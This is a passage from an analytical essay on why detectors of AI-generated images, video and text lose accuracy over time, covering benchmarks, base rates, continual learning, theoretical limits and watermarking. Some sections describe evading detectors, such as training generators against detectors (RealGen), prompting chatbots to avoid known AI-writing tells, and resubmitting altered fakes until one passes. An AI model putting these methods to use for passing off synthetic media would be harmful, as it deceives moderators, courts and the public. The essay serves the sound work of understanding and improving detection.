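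The labels, which combine keywords in the notes with Gemma 3's analysis of the post, picture and note, are imperfect. When the researchers checked a sample of images by hand, they agreed with 91% of the AI-generated labels and 92% of the false-caption labels. In the worst case, every mislabelled image belongs in the opposite half of the test. The measured gap between true and false positive rates would then be 1 − 0.09 − 0.08 = 0.83 times the real gap, and even a perfect detector would score only about 91%. But these errors lower scores in every period, so they can't produce a decline unless the labels also got worse over time.

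The general models may have had an advantage in this test. Gemma 3 was tested on images it had helped to label, although it had access to the note when labelling. Some volunteers also link to Grok's answers as evidence that an image is synthetic, and if Grok's answer prompted a note, that image would be easy for Grok to classify. Chrysidis and colleagues add that the vision-language models may have seen some of the test images in training. This is more likely for older images, so it could make the general models' decline look steeper than it was.

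CONVEX also contains only fakes that somebody noticed. Synthetic images that fooled everyone on X are missing, and they may well be harder for software to detect too, so the reported true positive rates could be too high for X as a whole. The early figures are the least certain because the dataset has only 1,524 synthetic images from 2023. The detectors and their thresholds were fixed, and the study doesn't report AUC, so it can't show how much of the loss a better threshold would recover.

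### A rough rate of decay

A convenient measure of what a detector has left is its margin over chance, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. A detector that guesses has a margin of zero, however often it flags things. When half the images are synthetic,

margin = 2 × accuracy − 1.

RINE's accuracy fell from 74.16% in early 2023 to 54.04% in late 2025, so its margin fell from about 48 points to 8. The middles of those two periods are 2.5 years apart. If the margin shrank by the same proportion every year, the time it took to halve was

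2.5 × ln 2 / ln(48.3 / 8.1) ≈ 0.97 years.

Gemma 3's accuracy fell from 75.44% to 65.38%. Its margin fell from about 51 points to 31, which gives a halving time of about 3.4 years.

This calculation uses only two points. Many different curves would pass through them, and the next 2.5 years may not resemble the last. The margins are also approximate, because the researchers balanced real and synthetic images within each year but not within each half-year. Constant label errors don't affect the halving times, since they shrink both margins by the same factor. Still, the two halving times differ by a factor of more than three on the same images, so it makes little sense to quote one rate of decay for detectors in general.

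### What a flag is worth

Half of the images in the CONVEX test were synthetic. A moderator or a newspaper's picture desk would normally see a much smaller share, so at the same error rates, a larger fraction of the images flagged as synthetic would be real.

Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 55% and a false positive rate of 15%, which are almost exactly GPT-5-mini's overall rates. It checks 10,000 images, of which 5% are synthetic. It flags 275 of the 500 synthetic images, but also 1,425 of the 9,500 real ones. About 16% of its 1,700 flags are correct, compared with 79% of GPT-5-mini's flags in the balanced test. For half of the flags to be correct when 5% of images are synthetic, the false positive rate would have to drop to 2.9%.

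A detector that has decayed does much worse. RINE's accuracy and true positive rate imply a false positive rate of about 26% in early 2023 and 31% in late 2025. If 5% of images were synthetic, about 13% of the images RINE flagged would have been synthetic in early 2023, and about 6% in late 2025. The late 2025 flags would have been almost useless to a moderator, because an image chosen at random would have had a 5% chance of being synthetic.

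### When only the threshold fails

As with compressed images, a detector may still rank new fakes above real images but score them below its old threshold. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (Thakur, Li and Stamp, 2026) reports a clear case.

They trained five detectors on human paintings and on synthetic art from two older generators, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion 2.1. For the test, they had software describe 10,000 other human paintings and gave the descriptions to a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, so each painting had a synthetic counterpart with a similar subject and style.

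The five detectors' true positive rates fell by 42 to 51 percentage points. The best one, built on CLIP, caught 99.7% of the synthetic art from the older generators but only 56.8% from the newer one. All five missed most of the fakes in the style of Realism, about two-thirds on average, but they caught 76% of those imitating Japanese ukiyo-e prints.

The CLIP detector's AUC on the new images was still 0.966, but it missed 43% of the fakes because many of their scores had fallen below the threshold of 0.5. Its false positive rate was only 0.2%, so there was plenty of room to lower the threshold. An operator could choose a new threshold using only genuine paintings, for example by setting it to flag 2% of them, but would need examples of the new fakes to measure how many the detector caught.

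The other four detectors had AUCs between 0.796 and 0.926, so they had lost more of their ability to rank the images. The low false positive rates are also less impressive than they look, because only the fakes had changed. The human paintings in the test came from the same collection as those used in training.

### Video and audio

There is no comparable series of measurements over time for video or sound, so the best evidence is a single large drop. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that had circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was lower on this material than on earlier test sets, by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. If those are reductions in the AUC itself, a video detector that scored 0.95 on an earlier test set would do no better than guessing on this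 one.

Commercial detectors did better, as did models given extra training on the new material, but neither matched human forensic analysts. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy on this test, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

One or two years of progress in generators probably explains part of these drops, but the comparison doesn't show how much, because the test sets also differed. The older ones were mostly tidy academic collections, while the new one contained whatever people had shared, in many languages and with the compression that sharing involves.

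### Testing in order of release

Researchers often test a detector on unfamiliar generators by leaving some generators out of its training. As *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) points out, this usually ignores the order in which the generators appeared. Researchers might train a detector on a generator from 2023 and test it on one from 2019, which doesn't show how well it will work on next year's generators.

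In *Online Detection of AI-Generated Images*, Epstein, Jain and colleagues (2023) collected 570,221 images, including synthetic ones from 14 generators dating from June 2020 to March 2023. They trained a detector on real images and images from the first generator, then tested it on all the others. They repeated the process, adding one generator at a time to the training data in order of release.

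Once a generator was in the training set, the detector caught at least 96% of its images, with an AUC that rounded to 1.00, and it kept catching them after the researchers added later generators. Results were mixed on generators it had not yet trained on. After the fifth generator, its AUC on the next release was usually 0.98 or higher, but the share of fakes it caught varied much more. In an extreme early case, the detector had a perfect AUC on a generator called GLIDE but caught only 15% of GLIDE's images. Adobe Firefly, the last in the series, remained difficult even after the detector had trained on the other 13 generators.

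Training a detector on one generator helped it detect related ones. Adding Latent Diffusion images to the training data improved results on its direct descendants, including Stable Diffusion, and also on Midjourney, whose design was secret. Detectors generally performed worse on generators released longer after the ones they were trained on.

Pellegrini, Cozzolino and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GenBench*, turn this procedure into a standard test with 36 generators released between 2017 and 2024. They divide the generators into nine groups of four, in order of release. At each step, a detector trains on every group so far and is then tested on the next one. The main scores are its average AUC and average accuracy on that next group. Pellegrini and colleagues conclude that traces carry over well within a family of generators, and that detectors have serious trouble when a generator with a completely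 new design appears.

The steps in this test span different lengths of time. The sixth group covers releases from November and December 2021, while the ninth covers July 2023 to August 2024, so the scores can't be converted into a loss per year. They are better evidence of how many releases ahead a detector remains accurate, and which releases lower its accuracy.

A test like this also becomes outdated. *AIGI-26* (2026) notes that benchmark scores reflect the generators available when the dataset was built, however broad its coverage. Another collection, *REALIS* (2026), puts most of its older generators in the training set and reserves its hardest test for commercial models and those released from late 2024 onwards. It includes five generators in both training and testing so researchers can compare familiar and unfamiliar fakes in the same test.

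### Evidence that newer detectors last longer

By the end of 2026, better detectors were available than the ones that did badly on CONVEX. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* presents FOX, another detector built on DINOv3. Its mean AUC was 0.961 across 33 generators absent from its training data, and 0.934 on the 14 newest, all released after December 2024.

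Those averages imply a mean AUC of about 0.98 for the other 19 generators, so FOX did do worse on recent ones. But most of the difference comes from one model, FLUX.2 Klein, where FOX's AUC was 0.536, close to guessing. Without that model, the mean for the newest generators would be 0.965. This fits what Pellegrini and colleagues found. A detector may work well on a dozen new generators and fail almost completely on the next, in which case a smooth halving time describes its average performance but not its performance on any particular release. An older detector, DeFake, scored 0.865 on FLUX.2 Klein, although FOX was much better overall.

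FOX's result is strong evidence that not every detector becomes useless within a year or two, but it isn't directly comparable with the CONVEX figures. More than 98% of FOX's synthetic training images came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose image generator dates from around the beginning of 2025. The test therefore measures accuracy about a year ahead, whereas the first and last periods in CONVEX are 2.5 years apart.

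The test images were probably also easier than the posts from X. At its standard threshold, BFree averaged 87.1% accuracy over the 33 generators but only 62.4% on the posts. (RINE scored about 60% on both, perhaps because it was already too out of date for the difference to matter.) If FOX's accuracy dropped as much as BFree's on posts from X, FOX would still be useful, but far from reliable enough to act on alone.

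FOX also has a threshold problem. Its AUC on Adobe Firefly was 0.900, but its accuracy at the standard threshold was only 58.7%, compared with an average of about 90% across all 33 generators.

### What retraining restores

The same paper shows how much of a detector's decline can come from old training data. The original RINE had a mean AUC of 0.581 over the 33 generators. On FLUX.2 Klein its AUC was 0.119, far worse than guessing, because it usually gave real photographs higher suspicion scores than the fakes. After retraining on the images used for FOX, RINE's mean AUC rose to 0.856, although it stayed below 0.5 on FLUX.2 Klein. Retraining did not improve BFree, whose mean AUC went from 0.922 to 0.916. New data evidently helps most when a detector's old data is no longer representative.

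The simplest way to retrain a detector is to start again with every image collected so far, as Pellegrini and colleagues do at each step. This works, but it requires keeping all the old images, and the collection keeps growing. Training the existing detector a little more on images from the new generator takes fewer resources, but it causes *catastrophic forgetting*. The new training changes the same numbers inside the network that the detector used to recognise older fakes, so the detector gets better at the new ones and worse at the old ones. This matters in practice because old generators remain available after new ones come out.

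*Continual learning* methods add new knowledge while limiting this damage. *SAIDO* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates how important each part of the network was for earlier generators and limits how much the most important parts can change. After learning nine generators in turn, its detector averaged 95.61% accuracy across all nine, compared with 89.63% for ordinary additional training. However, ordinary training was slightly more accurate on each new generator immediately after learning it, at 99.56% against 97.27%.

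*DECODE* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector can forget in two ways. The network's features may stop distinguishing old fakes from real images, or the features may still distinguish them while the final classifier has drifted towards the newest generator. On images from Google's Imagen 3, for example, the AUC stayed high while accuracy fell, and readjusting the classifier recovered most of the lost accuracy.

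Their method deals with each part separately. While the network learns a new generator, it discourages changes that overlap with those made for earlier ones. It also keeps 50 real and 50 synthetic images from each generator, and after every update it recalculates the classifier's weights W from all of them at once:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Each row of X holds the features of one stored image, Y holds the correct labels, and λ penalizes extreme weights (except, in the full version, the constant term). Every generator contributes the same number of images, so the newest one can't dominate.

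After training on eight generators in sequence, the detector averaged 99.36% accuracy, and its accuracy on earlier generators was on average 0.39 percentage points below its best. With ordinary additional training, a detector averaged 69.46% after the fourth generator but recovered to 96.91% by the eighth. The first detector scored 95.36% on eleven generators it had never seen, including 92.00% on GPT-Image-1.5 and 97.59% on Google's Nano Banana. The training order was deliberately varied rather than chronological, with a generator from 2019 coming after one from 2024, so these results are better evidence of how well the detector retains accuracy on earlier generators than of how well it will detect future ones.

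### The delay before each update

All of these methods need images from the new generator before they can learn to detect them. Computing time is a lesser obstacle. Pellegrini and colleagues designed their training set so that a moderately complex detector could learn from it in about 24 hours on a single workstation.

Collecting the images can be harder. Epstein and colleagues could use DALL-E 2 only through a website, so they gathered its images from Reddit and cropped off the visible mark that the DALL-E 2 site added. They took Midjourney's images from its Discord server. They couldn't be sure which version had made each picture, because the company might have changed the model without telling anyone. A detector's operator may not know that a new generator exists until its images have got past the detector.

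Frequent updates help, in theory by a predictable amount. If a detector's margin halves every year, and retraining restores it completely, its average margin between updates T years apart is

(1 − 2^(−T)) / (T ln 2)

times the fresh value. That is 72% for yearly updates and 92% for quarterly ones. But the formula assumes a steady decline, and new fakes don't arrive steadily. Chrysidis and colleagues found that notes about AI-generated pictures and videos often surged when a popular generator was released or became free to use. A detector retrained on a fixed schedule could therefore face the most fakes from a new generator before it has had any chance to learn from them.

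## Why tells stop working

Tells expire for three main reasons. Developers improve generators to please their customers, people who hear about a tell try to get rid of it, and makers of fakes throw away the attempts that came out badly. Each lowers P(F | synthetic), the share of fakes in circulation that show the flaw F. A remedy for one may do nothing about the others. For instance, keeping a test secret doesn't stop a developer from fixing how a generator renders hands because customers complained about them.

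### Better generators

Image generators would probably have become better at hands and lettering even if nobody had used those flaws to detect fakes, but this is hard to prove from pictures because the fixes that please customers also defeat detectors. Written text isn't synthetic media in the sense used here, but it gives clearer evidence. Language models have tells too, such as words they overuse, and researchers can count those words in the abstracts that scientists post each month.

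In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had language models released between 2022 and 2025 rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. Except for GPT-5 nano, the models strongly favoured the word "furthermore". In the abstracts that scientists posted, "furthermore" became much more common and then fell back almost to its earlier trend, perhaps because scientists had moved to GPT-5 nano or similar models. "Via" and "beyond", which newer models tend to put in titles, became unusually common in real titles from 2025. If scientists did change models, the new models removed one tell and introduced others without anyone trying to avoid detection.

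### Tells that become targets

The word "delve" seems to have declined for a different reason, which is that it became widely known as a sign of ChatGPT's writing. In March and April 2024, several papers pointed out words that ChatGPT overused. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted these words in abstracts posted between 2018 and 2024, and found that the best-known ones, including "delve", "intricate" and "realm", began to decline in April 2024. Use of "significant" kept rising. That April, Geng and Trotta had also identified it as a word ChatGPT overused, but their paper attracted far fewer citations.

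Other researchers attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that a new model would have produced a later drop, and that authors had probably started avoiding words that had gained a bad reputation. The timing supports them. The comparison with "significant" is weaker evidence, because the word is so ordinary that readers might not have found it suspicious even if the paper had been famous.

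Avoiding a published tell can take very little effort. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini not to use four of the listed words, it used them much less, though it didn't stop completely. Wikipedia's volunteers have compiled a detailed list of signs of AI writing, and Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes a plugin called Humanizer that gives the list to a chatbot as things to avoid.

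With images, a developer doesn't need a list of tells, because the detector can serve as the training signal. GANs have always worked this way. *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma* (Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya, 2021) points out that thousands of engineers are therefore unintentionally working to defeat detection.

Developers can now do the same with diffusion models. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RealGen*, trained a generator called FLUX.1-dev against two existing detectors. One looks for visible flaws, such as greasy-looking skin and malformed hands, and the other looks for invisible ones, such as abnormal noise. The generator makes a batch of images, and each detector scores how real every image seems. A third score measures how well the image matches the prompt. For each kind of score r, the training program calculates

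advantage = (r − mean of the batch) / standard deviation of the batch

and adds the three results. Suppose one detector gives four images scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. The mean is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the first image has an advantage of −1 and the last has an advantage of about 1.67. Training then makes the generator more likely to produce images like the last one and less likely to produce images like the first.

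Ye and colleagues used the same detector scores to train a language model that rewrites users' prompts. The model learned to add requests for "flaws and imperfections" and phrases such as "shot on iPhone". Giunti drilled wormholes in his panel for much the same reason. But Ye and colleagues wanted to make pictures more realistic, not to help forgers, and the detectors gave them an easy way to measure realism without depending on human taste. A published detector can therefore speed up the ordinary improvement of generators as well as deliberate evasion.

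The detector's developers can use a similar loop. Cao and colleagues adjust a generator to minimise the average of −log(1 − p), where p is the detector's estimated probability that an image is fake. This penalty is 4.6 when p is 99%, but only 0.01 when p is 1%. A second penalty keeps the images looking realistic. The adjusted generator produces convincing images that the detector misses, and the detector's developers can study them or use them for training. A forger with a copy of the detector could run the same procedure and publish the images.

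### Throwing away the failures

A maker can also get rid of a flaw without changing the generator. Suppose that 90% of a generator's pictures have a visible flaw, and that each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts is clean is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Suppose a generator leaves a flaw in 90% of its pictures. If every maker generated twenty pictures and published one without the flaw when there was one, only about 12% of the published fakes would have it. Anyone who tested the generator directly would still find the flaw in 90% of pictures and might conclude that the tell was excellent.

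Kamali and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of selection. They reused the prompts behind 39 of the synthetic images they had picked for their experiment to generate 482 more, which they didn't sort. The picked images were harder to recognise as synthetic than 84% of the unsorted ones. Picking lowered people's accuracy by 19 percentage points for Adobe Firefly, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 8 for Midjourney. The researchers had noticed that Midjourney's pictures often had a persistent artificial style, which may explain the smaller effect, since selection can only avoid flaws that some attempts lack.

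Sorting by eye is slow, and Kamali and colleagues call it a bottleneck for anyone who wants to make convincing fakes in bulk, but a detector can do the sorting instead. Leibowicz and colleagues describe a maker who keeps submitting slightly altered versions of a fake to a website that checks uploads. If the detector catches 99.9% of them and each version has an independent chance of passing, one should get through after about 1,000 attempts on average. If all the versions contain the same strong trace, the maker may never get one through, but if small changes steadily weaken the trace, it could take far fewer attempts.

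### The limit in principle

These causes all bring the fakes in circulation closer to genuine items. If the two became statistically identical, no detector that had only the item to examine could do better than guessing. *Total variation distance* (TV) measures how far they are from that point. Let S be the distribution of synthetic items and G the distribution of genuine ones. Then

TV = the largest value of |S(E) − G(E)| for any event E,

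where an event is anything that can be true of an item, such as "has six fingers" or "scores above 0.5 on this detector". TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when no item could come from both.

Suppose a feature appears in 30% of fakes and 20% of genuine items, and nothing else distinguishes them. TV is then 0.1. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains the same quantity as one minus the overlap. The overlap here is the smaller of 30% and 20% plus the smaller of 70% and 80%, which makes 90%. Schnell also derives the lowest possible average error when fakes and genuine items are equally common:

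lowest error = (1 − TV) / 2.

With a TV of 0.1, even a perfect detector would be wrong 45% of the time.

The limit on AUC follows in two steps. "The detector flags this item" is itself an event, so the true positive rate can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. Now plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate in a square with sides of length 1. AUC is the area under the resulting curve. The curve has to stay below a diagonal line that starts at height TV on the left edge, so it can't enter a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV. That triangle has an area of (1 − TV)²/2, which leaves

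AUC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

*Can AI-Generated Text Be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) derived this bound for text, and the mathematics is the same for pictures and sound. The highest possible AUC is 0.875 when TV is 0.5, and 0.595 when TV is 0.1. The best detector may not reach the bound. In the example with 30% and 20%, its AUC would be only 0.55. *Limits of Deepfake Detection* (Agarwal and Varshney, 2019) had already bounded the error of detecting GAN images in terms of how well the GAN performs.

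The bound is correct, but it doesn't establish that detection is about to become impossible, because nobody can calculate TV for all photographs and all synthetic pictures. A good test result does show that TV was reasonably large for the images in that test. For example, the detector FOX did little better than guessing on FLUX.2 Klein, but the older DeFake had an AUC of 0.865 on the same generator, which is possible only if TV was at least 0.48. FOX therefore failed to detect differences that were there, and its poor result doesn't show that the generator had reached the limit.

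TV also depends on what one compares. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human writing, since schoolchildren, novelists and people writing in a second language all write differently. In a 2023 experiment that Schnell describes, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT had enriched the essays' vocabulary, the rate fell to 11.6%. The detectors seem to have relied on how predictable the wording was, which differs statistically between some people and some machines but was a poor guide to who had written these essays. Another team trained detectors for one standardised exam and reported near-perfect results with no bias against non-native speakers. Photographs also vary between cameras and editing programs, so one detector can work very well on a newspaper's own photographs and badly on pictures from social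 media.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) points out that a watermark gets around the limit on detection by deliberately adding a difference between the distributions of human and AI-generated text.

### Judging many items together

The bound applies to whatever the detector examines, which can be several items together. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a social media account that may be a bot. A detector can judge the account's posts together because they all come from the same source. If the posts are independent and the synthetic and human sources differ at all, the TV between n synthetic posts and n human ones approaches 1 exponentially as n grows.

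The tell that appears in 30% of fakes and 20% of genuine items is much more reliable when counted across many items from one source. In 100 independent items, the expected count is 30 if the source is synthetic and 20 if it is genuine, so the best rule is to call the source synthetic when the count is 25 or more. This rule wrongly flags about 13% of genuine sources and misses about 11% of synthetic ones, for an average error of 12%, compared with 45% when judging a single item. With 400 items, the average error is about 1%.

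Detection requires more items as the difference between real and synthetic media shrinks. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, the number needed is proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions, so halving TV requires about four times as many items.

Independence is a strong assumption too. Someone who runs a fake account may use one generator and similar prompts for every picture, so a flaw in one will tend to appear in the rest. If the correlation between any two pictures is 0.1, then 100 pictures provide only about as much evidence as 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.1) ≈ 9 independent ones. Some accounts also mix real and synthetic pictures.

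The disagreement was partly between colleagues at the University of Maryland. In the university's *Is AI-Generated Content Actually Detectable?*, Soheil Feizi, who worked on the upper bound, says the bound makes reliable detectors very unlikely, while Furong Huang, one of Chakraborty's co-authors, thinks detection is possible with enough examples. Both can be right, because a platform looking for networks of fake accounts has thousands of posts to examine, while an editor with one anonymous photograph can't collect more from the same source.

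Geng and Trotta found changes in vocabulary across more than a million abstracts, but Binoculars, a leading text detector, hardly distinguished individual abstracts from versions that a language model had revised. The researchers suggest measuring how often common words appear across many papers, and say that reliably detecting individual texts may be impossible.

### Traces that nobody can see

Software can still detect fakes that people can't tell from photographs, because people ignore most of the information in a picture. Two sets of pictures can look equally realistic and still have a total variation distance (TV) close to 1 if the pixels of one set contain a faint pattern that the other lacks.

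RealGen provides some evidence that visible and invisible flaws disappear at different rates. Ye and colleagues compared their training method with two versions that rewarded the generator for high scores from PickScore and HPSv2.1, programs that predict human preferences. They tested the resulting pictures with Effort, a detector of invisible traces that was not used in the training, and with GPT-5, which they told to look for visible flaws. The first two columns of numbers show the average probability that each assigned to a picture being real. The last column shows how often GPT-5 rated a synthetic picture as more realistic than a real photograph.

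| Training | Effort | GPT-5 | Preferred to a real photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 14.9% | 43.0% | 12.6% |
| Human preferences (PickScore) | 12.8% | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Human preferences (HPSv2.1) | 11.5% | 39.0% | 19.1% |
| Detectors | 31.7% | 92.8% | 43.4% |

Training on human preferences made the pictures more convincing beside real photographs, but Effort's scores fell slightly, so in this experiment it did not reduce the invisible traces. Training against detectors more than doubled Effort's average score. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had learned realism in general, not just how to fool the two detectors used in training. Even so, Effort rated the pictures more likely fake than real, while GPT-5 rated them almost certainly real.

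The invisible traces were also hard to remove when the generator was trained directly against them. The average score from the detector used in training to find invisible traces rose only from 21% to 38%, while the score from the detector for visible flaws rose from 41% to 71%. The training run was short, at about 230 steps on eight processors, so a determined developer could probably do better. Ye and colleagues also don't give the scores that real photographs would get from these detectors, so it isn't clear how far the generator's images were from matching them.

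### Which tells should last

A tell should last longest if it is hard to remove. The excess of high frequencies in early generators was easy to remove because it came from one replaceable component. A trace that comes from a generator's overall design, or from the way it learns, would be harder to remove because the developer might have to retrain the whole model or accept worse pictures. The low- and middle-frequency traces that recent detectors use may be of this kind, though nobody has shown this.

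A tell is also more likely to last if it doesn't affect how good a picture looks, because customers won't ask for a fix. But a forger can then remove it without spoiling the picture, and this is especially easy if ordinary compression destroys the tell.

Tells that makers don't know about should last longer than famous ones, as the word "significant" outlasted "delve". Makers can't deliberately avoid a tell they don't know about, or pick out by eye the fakes that lack it, but a new model can still remove it by accident. Makers who keep only the fakes that a detector misses can also select against a tell without knowing what it is.

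Finally, a weak tell can remain useful when a detector pools evidence from many items. A maker who would discard nineteen pictures to get one good one may not do that for every post on hundreds of accounts, so selection is less of a threat. Misshapen hands had almost none of these advantages, because customers disliked them, they were well known, and a maker could avoid them by trying again.

### Secret tests and public evidence

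If makers of synthetic media target published tells, the obvious response is to keep the best tests secret. The easier a detector is for people to use, the easier it is for makers to get around, a problem Leibowicz and colleagues call the *detection dilemma*.

The risk that a maker of synthetic media will evade a detector depends on what the maker can obtain. A skilled maker with a copy of the trained detector can train a generator to evade it. A maker who can only submit items and see the results can still keep trying variations. Publishing a description of the detector without the trained model is less risky, because few people have the data and skill to rebuild the detector. An organisation reveals less if it limits who can use the detector and how often, and least if it keeps the detector's existence secret.

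Every visible use of a tell gives information to people who make fakes, though. If a platform removes a fake immediately, its maker learns that this version failed and can try another. A delayed response that doesn't identify the item reveals less. A platform that only counts fakes for its own statistics reveals nothing, but it also leaves them online.

Keeping a detector secret does not help it detect new kinds of fake. Leibowicz and colleagues report results from Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge, which tested entries on videos made by Facebook and on videos from its users. The entry that came first on Facebook's own videos was right about 83% of the time on those, but only 57% of the time on users' videos. The best entry on users' videos was right 65% of the time. Nobody had made those videos to beat the entries, so secrecy would not have helped. Secrecy also does not fully protect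 against adversarial training. RealGen's results on Effort suggest that training a generator to fool public detectors also makes it fool a secret one more often.

Keeping tests secret also causes problems for defenders. Researchers can't improve a detector they have never seen, and small newsrooms may have no good detector to use. People may also distrust a verdict that comes without an explanation. Leibowicz and colleagues recommend a compromise where a few trusted organisations share the strongest detectors and use them sparingly, while more people get weaker ones. Journalists could send an especially harmful item to an organisation with a stronger detector. This seems sensible for platforms and newspapers, which mostly need to decide what to investigate or publish.

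Courts need more openness about detectors. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that Canadian judges should rely on existing tools such as authentication, chain of custody and cross-examination. A lawyer can't usefully cross-examine an expert who refuses to explain how a detector works or how often it is wrong. Secrecy would also make it harder to answer people who falsely claim that genuine evidence is synthetic. In one Ontario case that Lee cites, the court accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage. If the prosecution had defended the footage with a secret detector, the court would have had to take the result on trust.

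The position in the United States is less settled. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) presents an article arguing that the federal rules of evidence assume judges and juries can distinguish genuine from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they can't. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), OpenAI and Meta have warned that deepfakes could cause trouble for American courts, though few cases have appeared so far. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving new rules for AI. Investigators could still use a secret detector to decide which video to look into, then seek evidence that the other side can check, such as the original recording or a witness.

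### How far the comparison with art holds

Forgers can use a public test to practise. The art forger Beltracchi says he sent finished works to laboratories for testing. RealGen's training also tests the pictures it produces, but with a new batch at every step and an automatic correction after each result.

The comparison is much weaker for the other causes. A forger of old masters means to deceive, whereas most developers who repair a flaw want better pictures. Forgery techniques also spread slowly. Joni could teach a pupil to make convincing cracks, but that didn't improve the work of forgers elsewhere. When a developer updates a generator, everybody who uses it gets the repair at once, including people who never knew about the flaw. Forgers are also less able than generator users to make many versions and keep the best. Van Meegeren worked seven months on the *Supper at Emmaus* and could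 hardly have painted twenty.

A painting also contains much more than its maker can control. When Trotter forged his village scene in 1985, he could not have known that a laboratory would one day date a speck of its oil. Each new instrument gives examiners information that earlier ones didn't, which can raise the TV in the bound between genuine paintings and forgeries. A digital file has no physical material to sample. Schnell contrasts a finished text with the person in Turing's imitation game, who has to answer new questions, and a picture file is like the finished text. A better detector can find patterns in the pixels that older ones missed, but it can't add to the information they contain. Copies that people have compressed and shared contain even less information than the original.

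The biggest difference from art forgery is time. Conservators exposed the *Madonna of the Veil* long after its sale, and their findings still mattered because the painting still existed and people still cared who had made it. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine a school bully who only needs a fake video to stay online for a few hours, and a market manipulator who only needs to fool trading software for a fraction of a second. A detector that arrives a month later stops neither of them. A disputed recording in a long lawsuit is more like a painting, since experts can re-examine it with better tools as long as somebody has kept the original file.

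## Watermarks added by the generator

A watermark is a signal that the developer adds on purpose, so detecting it doesn't depend on flaws that developers keep removing. The detector looks for it with a secret key, or with a neural network trained together with the one that adds it. Even if synthetic pictures were otherwise indistinguishable from photographs, marking them could raise the total variation distance between the two distributions from 0 to nearly 1.

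More realistic output doesn't by itself make a watermark harder to detect. A developer can put the same mark on the output of next year's generator, and the old detector will find it without retraining. The weak points of watermarking are who adds a mark and what happens to the picture afterwards.

### Marking the finished image

HiDDeN, a widely used scheme, trains two networks together. *The Stable Signature* (2023), which builds on it, describes an encoder that embeds a k-bit message in a picture and an extractor that tries to read the message back. Between these steps, the training program randomly edits the picture, so the networks learn to hide the message where it will survive such edits.

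For each bit, the extractor estimates the probability p that the bit is 1. The penalty is −ln p if the bit is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if it is 0. If the bit is 1, the penalty is 0.11 for an estimate of 0.9 and 2.3 for an estimate of 0.1. HiDDeN also penalises visible changes, because otherwise the encoder could write the message visibly across the picture.

*The Stable Signature* keeps only the watermark extractor. It retrains the decoder of a latent diffusion model until every picture the model makes contains one chosen message, so no separate marking step is needed.

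### How many bits have to match

Suppose the message has 48 bits. Editing will often damage a few of them, so the detector has to accept a picture in which most of the bits match. But the extractor also outputs 48 bits for an ordinary photograph, and some of those will match by luck. If each bit behaves like a fair coin toss, the chance of 41 or more matches is

[C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] / 2⁴⁸ = 87,825,941 / 281,474,976,710,656 ≈ 3.1 × 10⁻⁷,

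where C(48,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 48. That is about 3 in 10 million. With a threshold of 40, the chance would be about 17 in 10 million, so 41 is the lowest threshold that keeps it below one in a million.

A threshold of 41 allows up to seven wrong bits. If each bit independently has a 95% chance of being correct after editing, the detector still detects the watermark in 99.8% of marked pictures. At 85%, it detects only 57%.

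The false positive rate is accurate only if the extractor's bits for unmarked pictures behave like independent coin tosses. If the bits came in 24 identical pairs instead, at least 21 pairs would have to match, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,200, more than 400 times higher than for independent bits. Even with independent bits, if a company gives 1,000 customers a different message each and checks every picture against all of them, the chance of a false match could be as high as 1 in 3,200.

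In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers often calculate very low false positive rates from assumptions, and that the results can be misleading. Gowal's team instead counts errors on large sets of real examples. This takes many images, since a false positive rate of 3 in 10 million would produce only about three errors in 10 million unmarked images.

### Marking the initial noise

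Developers can also put the watermark in the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. In *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023), the software chooses this noise so that its Fourier transform contains a particular pattern near the centre, which serves as the key. The model then turns the noise into a picture in the usual way.

To check a picture, the detector runs the diffusion model backwards and recovers an approximation of the starting noise. It takes the Fourier transform of that noise and adds up the differences from the key over the marked area M:

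distance = Σ |recovered value − key value|, over all points in M.

If the distance is below a chosen threshold, the detector reports a watermark. The scheme takes its name from keys made of concentric rings. Rotating a picture also rotates its Fourier transform, and rings look the same after rotation, so the mark should still be detectable in a rotated copy.

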